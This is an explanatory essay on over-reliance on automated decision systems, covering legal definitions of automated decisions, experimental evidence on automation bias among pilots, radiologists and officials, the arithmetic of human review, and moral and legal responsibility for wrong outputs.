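# Over-reliance on automated decision systems: ethical critiques and legal accountability

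## What is an automated decision system, and what counts as relying on it too much?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses as the basis for one. Welfare agencies use these systems to pick claims for investigation, employers to sift job applications, insurers to settle claims, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again. An official, doctor or judge often still signs the decision. Over-reliance occurs when that person follows a wrong output even though the available evidence would have shown the mistake.

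Psychologists were studying this behaviour in pilots in simulated cockpits by the early 1990s. Philosophers have since argued over who deserves blame for it, and courts and legislatures over who has to explain the decision, reverse it or pay for the harm. Besides the person who signs the decision, two organisations are usually involved. The provider makes the system available, and the deployer uses it. A typical pair is a software company and the city welfare office that buys its product.

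### Software that decides and software that advises

In a fully automated system, no person takes part in the individual decision. For example, an online lender's website can collect an applicant's details, fetch a credit score and refuse the loan in seconds. In a decision support system, the software makes a recommendation and a person formally decides. A loan officer might see the same score with a recommendation to refuse the loan, then accept or change that recommendation.

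In practice, there is no sharp line between automated and human decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells federal departments when they must follow the country's rules on automated decision systems. It treats a decision as partially automated whenever software gives the officer an assessment, score or summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor argues that a process is in effect automated if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner.

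Legal duties often depend on how far a decision is automated. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and American states have set different thresholds. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, applies its rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a tool falls outside that description only if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is one version of a test that lawyers call meaningful human involvement, which depends on whether the reviewer had the authority, competence and information to change the outcome, and used them.

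The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is broader than the Californian rules. It covers technology that processes personal data to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, and imposes duties when the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome in fields such as jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The Colorado law can therefore cover a hiring score that the Californian rules do not, such as one that a trained recruiter actually weighs against the rest of the application.

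### Rules, scores and generated text

Some systems apply fixed rules written by a programmer, such as rejecting benefit applicants under 18. Anyone who can read the rule can find out why a claim failed. Canada's directive doesn't cover such a check when a regulation states the age limit, because the program doesn't replace anyone's judgment. The EDPS, however, counts rule-based software as automated decision-making. The broader definition is safer because a programmer can misread the law, and the program will then get every affected case wrong in the same way.

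A bank's software can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent by comparing it with past payments whose outcome the bank knows. It gives the payment a statistical score between 0 and 1, and somebody at the bank chooses the score above which the software blocks a payment. If the scores are well calibrated, about two in ten payments that score 0.8 are honest, so a bank that blocks them will refuse some honest customers even when the software is working properly.

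A language model generates text from patterns in very large collections of writing. A welfare officer might use one to condense a forty-page file into half a page before ruling on a claim. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such output is hard to check because it can be partly correct and because fabricated statements are worded as confidently as true ones. Omissions are even harder to spot, since an officer who reads only the summary can't tell that it left out a doctor's letter.

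Canada's directive covers a summary of this kind, according to its guide. Colorado's act exempts a tool that an individual uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review. The Canadian approach seems to fit the risk better, because a summary that omits an important page can decide a claim as surely as a low score can.

### Reliance and its two failures

Reliance is the behaviour of adopting a system's output or letting the system act. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, observe that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. An officer who has to close eighty files by Friday is in roughly that position.

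In their terms, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as over-reliance to delegate a task that a person should have done. The definition should also consider whether contrary evidence was available, because that affects blame. A clerk who passes on a wrong figure that nobody in the office could have checked has relied on a faulty system, but has not over-relied on it.

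Under-reliance gets less attention but can do as much damage. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate machine diagnosis, and whose patient may die as a result. Psychologists study this problem as algorithm aversion, having found that people who have seen a system make a mistake tend to avoid it even when it outperforms them.

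Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated cues instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong cue. For example, an officer might stop a payment because the screen shows a fraud warning, even though pay slips in the file explain the discrepancy. It can also lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no cue. The same officer might accept an obviously forged document because the software did not flag it.

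Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a response counts as biased only if contrary evidence was available to consult. They also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload from automation bias. If an agency allows ten seconds per file, its reviewers will rubber-stamp outputs, approving them without really examining them, and training on bias will not fix this because it does not give them more time.

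### A thousand cases

The usual remedy is human oversight, in which people monitor, check, override or stop a system. Suppose a welfare agency has a system that is right in 900 of every 1,000 cases, and a reviewer checks each output. The reviewer catches 30 of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 50 of the correct outputs.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 850 (final decision right) | 50 (final decision wrong) | 900 |
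| System wrong | 70 (final decision wrong) | 30 (final decision right) | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Together, the system and the reviewer are right in 850 + 30 = 880 cases, 20 fewer than the system alone. The reviewer approved 70 of the system's errors and added 50 new ones.

The reviewer accepted 70 percent of the wrong outputs and rejected under 6 percent of the right ones, so at first sight over-reliance looks like the whole trouble. But the smaller percentage applies to nine times as many cases. In general, let *p* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The pair's accuracy is then

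*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

and this exceeds *p* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the rate of wrongful overturning. For one that is right 99 percent of the time, it has to be more than ninety-nine times as high. The reviewer in the example, placed over that better system, would spoil about 55 correct decisions with only ten errors available to catch.

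This is one way in which a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone, and the EDPS lists the belief that they cannot as a common wrong assumption about oversight. This does not mean that the agency should remove the reviewer. A colleague who approved everything unread would make 900 correct decisions, more than the reviewer who tried to check them. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about experiments, where a participant who always follows an accurate system will perform well without ever having told good advice from bad.

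Agreement rates are no better as a measure, because they don't show how often the system was right. The reviewer in the example agreed with the system in 92 percent of cases. The EDPS reports that an outside audit of VioGén, the Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That would be excellent work if the system was right 95 percent of the time and the officers caught the rest, but alarming if it was right 70 percent of the time.

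The arithmetic also counts every mistake equally, ignoring how much each one harms the person affected. Suppose each of the 30 errors the reviewer caught would have cut off a family's income, while each of the 50 new errors overpays someone by a month's benefit. If a wrongful cut-off is more than five-thirds as bad as an overpayment, the reviewer does more good than harm despite the lower score. The table also doesn't show who the errors affect. The 70 errors the reviewer missed might be spread randomly across claimants, or they might all affect claimants with irregular earnings.

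The table does not show how well the reviewer would have done unaided. *Reliance Drills* uses that comparison to sort machine advice into better than, similar to or worse than the human's own answer. If the agency's staff used to get 800 cases right, the pair looks like a success. The table also omits whether the files contained anything that would have exposed the 70 errors. If some files did not, 70 overstates the over-reliance. Because the table assumes yes-or-no answers, it has no column for a generated summary that is mostly right. It ends when the reviewer signs, before any appeal. How many of the 120 wrong decisions stand depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed.

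### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose one of the 70 is a woman whose payments stop because the software matched her with a stranger's earnings and a caseworker approved the output. Several people and one program are "responsible" for this, in different senses of the word.

Anything that helped cause the result is causally responsible for it, including the typing error in the earnings record, the matching software and the caseworker's click. Causal responsibility does not imply blame, and software can have it just as a storm can.

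To be morally responsible for an action is to deserve blame or credit for it. Philosophers usually require that the person had control over the action and was in a position to know what they were doing, as the philosopher Trystan Goetze explains in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. A caseworker who had the woman's pay slips open and ignored them meets both conditions, but one who saw a red flag on a screen, with no file and no power to override it, may meet neither. When nobody seems to meet the conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

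Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The head of the agency may owe that explanation to a parliamentary committee even if they had never heard of the case. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It can arise without fault, as when the law makes manufacturers of hazardous materials pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Goetze recalls that Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, proposed the same rule for software developers in the 1990s.

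More often, liability depends on negligence. A person is legally negligent when they owe a duty of care, fail to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and cause harm as a result. The woman's lawyer would argue that a reasonable caseworker would have opened the file. Jovchevski and colleagues use "negligence" in a moral sense, for operators who never consult readily accessible evidence. A lawyer would still have to prove the legal duty and the harm.

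If the decision came from a public body, she may also be able to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully, normally without deciding the claim afresh. The court checks whether the agency had the power to act as it did, followed a fair procedure and considered everything it had to. If the agency failed on any of these, the court usually sets the decision aside or sends it back. Due process is the fair procedure that the state owes a person before taking something from them, including notice, reasons and a hearing. It protects people whose payments the agency was right to stop as well as those it wronged, so a due process complaint can succeed even if the system is accurate.

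### The IBM slide

An early statement of the worry, which circulates as a photograph of a page, is that "a computer can never be held accountable", so management decisions must stay with people. Writers generally attribute the page to an IBM presentation or training manual from 1979.

The evidence for that is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. The person who posted it said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched the collection several times for someone else who had asked about the page and could not find it, although branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. IBM's own website now quotes the line in Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, which credits it to "IBM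 Training Manual, 1979" without further detail. The page may well be genuine, but its date and origin rest on one person's account.

Its argument is also incomplete. The premise holds because no one can demand reasons from a program, as the word was understood in 1979, or punish it. But the conclusion follows only if no person answers for what the program produces, and an organisation can appoint someone to do so. Goetze describes how this can fail for a refused loan applicant, who may not know how the computer reached its decision or whom to petition about it.

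## How often do people follow a wrong machine recommendation, and why?

The imaginary welfare reviewer in the table above accepted 70 percent of the system's errors. In experiments, real people have accepted errors at similar rates and at much lower ones, depending on who was deciding, what they could check and how the machine presented its advice.

### Pilots, students and false alarms

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes an early and much-cited experiment in which pilots faced an engine fire in a flight simulator. Some pilots used a paper checklist. Others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 percent of the pilots with the electronic checklist followed the advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of the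 pilots with the paper checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake, so the automated advice seems to account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

Pilots' own accounts of how they rely on automation are also unreliable. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another trial, in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message on the cockpit's alert display. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in a simulator study that pilots tended to remember confirming cues that had never appeared. A caseworker's sincere recollection of having checked the file is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

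The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error, acting on a false cue and missing events that the machine also missed. In the main experiment in her report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

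Across 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a false instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (about 65 percent), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Although the aid caused a new kind of mistake, the students who had it did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. The students were not pilots and had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful than professionals would be, but the pilots in the simulators hardly did better.

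### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Most of the recent experiments are in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

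| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers are startling, but there are reasons to discount them. Nobody's treatment depended on the readings, and a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The radiologists also never rated the images unaided, so the gap between the columns includes the help given by good advice as well as the harm done by bad advice, and only the harm is over-reliance.

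Two other studies include the missing baseline, which is how people perform without the machine. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Where the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers in each group, one person who was unusually trusting or dismissive of the software could shift the result considerably.

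*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, compares participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct advice, 13.0 points, but lost 9.6 points to wrong advice. If those effects held at other error rates, the AI would improve students' overall accuracy whenever it was right in more than about 42 percent of cases (9.6 / (13.0 + 9.6) ≈ 0.42). For the participants as a whole, the threshold would be about 26 percent. Over-reliance on this scale does some harm, but the harm is fairly small if the system is reasonably accurate.

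### Officials and risk scores

A benefits officer or judge has more discretion than a radiologist, and often no later test will show who was right. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites Green and Chen's experiments on risk scores, such as estimates of whether a defendant will offend again, among studies showing that algorithmic outputs can change how people weigh evidence, confidence and responsibility. A judge who sees a high score might reject the recommendation to detain and still give an old conviction more weight than before. Counting how often judges agree with the software would not reveal this influence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also cite Green and Chen for the finding that people who oversee a system can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own.

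In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, possibly because the scandal had made them more cautious.

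Comparing a machine's advice with a human expert's shows only whether people defer more to the machine. An official who follows every adviser too readily would show no such difference, but would still be unable to act as a check on the machine. Selective adherence would also complicate the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that a reviewer catches all errors at the same rate. If the rate is high for claimants the officer finds sympathetic and low for the rest, the errors that survive review will fall mostly on people the officer already suspected.

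### Saving effort or trusting too much

Psychologists explain automation bias in two main ways. On the first account, people economise on mental effort. Checking gauges or reading a file is work, and a machine's output offers a shortcut, so they take it without looking further. On the second account, people trust the machine more than its record warrants, and so they may side with it even after seeing evidence against it. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when the contrary evidence is already in front of the person. If the trouble is effort, the bias should disappear. If it is trust, the bias should persist. (The difference also matters morally, because neglecting to look and overruling what one has seen are different failings.)

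Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people discount gauges that contradict a computer. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose between the two 18 times, and the stated reliability of each source varied between choices. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. A version about a car's warning computer, with 69 other students, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had obeyed false instructions because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and discounted them.

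That is decent evidence for the effort account, though the scenarios removed almost everything that makes checking hard. The students had time, knew the exact reliability of each source, and did not have to gather the information themselves. They also differed in ways that are not visible in the average. In the aircraft scenario, individual scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, so some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

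Eye-tracking data support the effort account for omission errors. Sánchez reviews a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71 percent when working alone but only 39 percent with the AI's output on screen. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they looked at the cancers less often and for less time when they could see the output. The absence of a mark was enough to have this effect, even though nobody had told the readers that the breast was healthy.

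In other experiments, people deferred to the machine after forming their own view. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own answer with a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7 percent of the total, far below the rates in the cockpit and mammography experiments, but a harmful switch was not possible in most of the 560 estimates.

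One could object that these experts were not biased. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the software do well may reasonably defer to it, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever people rely on a system more than its performance warrants, however unsure they feel. This defines "overtrust" but does not establish whether the pathologist reasoned badly, which one would want to know before blaming anyone.

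Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found cleaner evidence in a trust game, where players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing how that stranger had behaved before. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect. However, Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. People seem to trust machines more than human experts in some settings but not in others.

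People's own explanations are also mixed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited that trust.

The two accounts probably describe different stages of one process, since people check less when they trust more. Skitka's flight students fit this reading. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But those who believed that following it made them more accurate obeyed more false instructions (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility (0.66). Students who thought it often gave false instructions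 made fewer errors. Skitka describes this last relation the other way round in the text, but the correlations in the accompanying table are negative.

Neither account explains why some people defer to protect themselves, and may sign off on an output even when they can see it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. In the United States, doctors who depart from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers.

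### The Patriot missile incidents

During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, report that the operators acted on the system's automated classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

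This looks like overtrust, because the operators had seen signs that the system was unreliable and followed it anyway. But a crew that believes a missile is approaching has little time to investigate, and Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. There was also no comparison crew working without the classification. The incidents show how much can depend on accepting a single classification, but they are weaker evidence of what the operators were thinking.

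### What raises or lowers the effect

Automation bias increases when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the analysis, and when it does not indicate its confidence in each case, according to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. A screen that reads "stop payment" is therefore riskier than one that reads "declared earnings are 400 euros below the tax record", even if both rest on the same calculation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) stress in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that individual, motivational and organisational factors contribute alongside design.

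Workload and time pressure are common explanations for over-reliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase it, and *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that reducing people's mental load lowers it. But over-reliance can occur without either. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated computer system. Even in the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. In the pathology study, time pressure left the number of harmful switches about the same but made each one worse, because the experts moved further towards the AI's answer. An agency that gives its staff more time per file should therefore expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

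Experience made the radiologists in the table above less likely to follow wrong recommendations, and it helped the readers of brain scans even more. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Perhaps years of reading mammograms give radiologists knowledge they can check a suggestion against, while years of flying with a dependable autopilot may mostly teach pilots to assume all is well when it gives no warning. If so, ten years of clicking through a system's outputs would not make a caseworker better at catching its errors.

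Lawyers are most interested in personal accountability, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Computer Says No* and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* both report that people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly. However, when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this correlation was found after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Naming a responsible official on a form may therefore do little to make that person check recommendations more carefully.

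A second person does not necessarily help. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error.

### How the opposite tendency can also be real

Algorithm aversion seems to contradict the findings on over-reliance, but it is just as well documented. People avoid systems they have seen err, and they often prefer a human's recommendation to a system's and consider it more valuable, according to *Computer Says No*.

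Whether people follow a wrong recommendation depends partly on whether they have already seen the machine make mistakes. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, most participants initially expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one. Such trust tends to fall when people see mistakes, but it can recover without good reason. Participants who heard an explanation of why the aid might err trusted it more, even after learning that it had made twice as many errors as they had. People therefore become averse to a system when they notice its errors, while automation bias persists because they have stopped checking for them. An officer might distrust a fraud detector that once wrongly accused a neighbour, but never question the program that calculates benefit amounts.

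According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the type of task and the level of automation also indicate which tendency will prevail. Choosing whether to consult an algorithm is a different task from monitoring a system that is already running.

The same person can also show both failures on the same day, because low trust does not guarantee low reliance. Skitka's students underrated their aid yet followed its false instructions. A manager who warns staff against the software will probably make them overturn more of its correct outputs as well as more of its errors. Reviewers improve the result only by telling good outputs from bad, and general suspicion doesn't help them do that any more than general trust does.

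### Language models and the loss of skill

Research on language models has so far found physicians both following wrong advice and failing to use correct advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are far better, so the scores are no longer a good measure of what AI can do in diagnosis. They do show that doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that performed better than they did. The researchers suggested that some doctors had prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but they did not test this.

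In a second trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy could consult a language model on six cases. For some of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course evidently did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

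Sánchez offers an explanation that fits the effort account. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it, so the doctor either repeats the whole job or accepts the answer unchecked. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a welfare officer will find a generated assessment of a claim harder to check than a single flagged figure.

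People who rely on a system for long enough may also lose the ability to work without it. The only direct evidence in Sánchez's review comes from four Polish centres for colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced detection software, 1,443 in total. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The comparison was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts.

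Patients seem to benefit while the software is on. In a randomised trial of 685 people, also in Sánchez's review, similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Lost skill would do harm when the software is unavailable or wrong, which is when an organisation relies on its human reviewer. Trainees may be worse off than the Polish doctors, since they could come to depend on a system before they have acquired the skill.

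### Do better systems make over-reliance more harmful?

If a system is right in a share *p* of cases and its reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, then

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

of all cases end in an error that the reviewer let through. A more accurate system shrinks the first factor. It may enlarge the second, because people who seldom meet an error have less reason to look for one and less practice at finding it. But the second factor can never exceed 1, which limits the damage.

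The imaginary agency's first system made 100 errors in every 1,000 cases, and the reviewer missed 70 of them. If the agency switches to a system that is right 99 percent of the time and the reviewer stops checking, 10 errors remain. A better system leaves more errors only if the reviewer was good at catching them and the improvement is modest. For example, a reviewer who catches 80 of the first system's errors leaves 20. If a new system is right 97 percent of the time and the reviewer trusts it enough to stop checking, 30 remain.

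The best field evidence supports the hopeful side of this calculation. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The benefit outweighed any over-reliance that occurred. Sánchez warns, though, that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect benefits but not harms.

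Even if a system makes fewer errors overall, each person it gets wrong can be worse off. When a system is 99 percent accurate, a claimant it gets wrong faces an official who has almost never seen it fail and who may no longer remember how to work out the claim by hand. The case for relying on a system because it makes fewer errors also depends on somebody knowing how accurate it is. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. The doctors using it saw one patient at a time, so they could not calculate these rates themselves.

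## What do studies of technology in its social setting say goes wrong?

Psychologists have mostly studied the person using the software. Researchers in science and technology studies, who examine how technologies and societies shape each other, also ask who bought the software, what targets managers set, how many staff are left and what happens to people when the software is wrong about them. They call the whole arrangement a sociotechnical system, and they think it should be judged as a whole because a model that was accurate in testing can still fail within it.

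### Weizenbaum's limit

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised an early version of this worry. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of a user's sentences and turning them into questions. The method was simple, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

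In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand certain tasks, such as the decisions of judges and psychiatrists, to computers even if computers can do them. A machine might sometimes reach the correct answer, Weizenbaum wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*).

According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, Weizenbaum separated deciding, which is calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. That helps with the easy cases. Working out a pension from years of contributions is calculation, and the argument gives no reason to keep a program away from it. Whether a claimant who left out a week's earnings was dishonest or merely confused is a matter of judgment. But the word "necessarily" needs more support than the passage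 gives it. If a statute lists the grounds for a decision and a program applies only those, it is hard to see what is unacceptable about them. (Whether a correct decision can still wrong someone is a separate question for philosophers.)

Weizenbaum's other argument is easier to test. In 1972 he warned that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", which leaves nobody to argue with. Anyone can check whether this is true of a particular agency by asking who can explain a decision and who can change it.

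### Five traps and a fraud score

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court or an employer. They were addressing computer scientists who were trying to build fair software, and who usually treated a system as a box with inputs and outputs and called it fair if the outputs satisfied a formula. The paper describes five "traps" that people fall into when they overlook the institution. For example, the institution could be a city welfare agency that buys software to estimate how likely each benefit claim is to be fraudulent, and whose investigators examine the claims with high scores.

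The framing trap is to model the software and leave out the people who act on its output. Suppose a score wrongly flags 100 of every 1,000 honest claimants in each of two districts, so the provider can truthfully say it treats the districts alike. If investigators dismiss 60 of those flags after a quick look in the first district but only 20 in the second, 40 honest people face a full investigation in the first and 80 in the second. Selbst and colleagues make the same point about judges, who follow risk scores in some cases and depart from them in others. The provider's guarantee covers only the scores, but whether someone goes to jail or loses a benefit also depends on how people use them.

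The portability trap arises when another city buys the product. In the first city, 5 percent of claims are fraudulent, and the score flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of honest ones. Of 10,000 claims, it flags 400 fraudulent and 950 honest ones, so about 30 percent of flagged claims are fraudulent. In a city where 0.5 percent of claims are fraudulent, the same score flags 40 fraudulent and 995 honest ones, so only about 4 percent of flagged claims are fraudulent. Something similar happened with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in American bail hearings. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in the data it was built on, and that courts there detain too many people as a result.

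A statistician could correct for the lower fraud rate, but other differences between the cities would not show up in the data. For example, a flag might prompt a phone call in one city and stop the payments in the other.

Designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. For example, an agency might score two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 100 fraudulent claims in the first and 50 in the second. If it wants to catch 80 percent of the fraud in each group and wants half of the flags in each to be correct, it must flag 80 of the 900 honest people in the first group (8.9 percent) and 40 of the 950 in the second (4.2 percent). An honest member of the first group is then about twice as likely to be flagged, and no program can remove that gap without changing one of the other two figures. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal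 courts, involved a similar conflict between measures. Journalists at ProPublica objected that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that the test was equally accurate for each.

Mathematics cannot determine which fairness measure to relax. That choice depends partly on what happens to the people flagged, since a flag that leads to a phone call is easier to excuse than one that leaves someone without money. Fairness also depends on the reasons for a decision, which formulas about outcomes leave out. If an agency stops one payment because of a forged payslip and another because the claimant has a foreign surname, the outcomes are the same even though the reasons differ.

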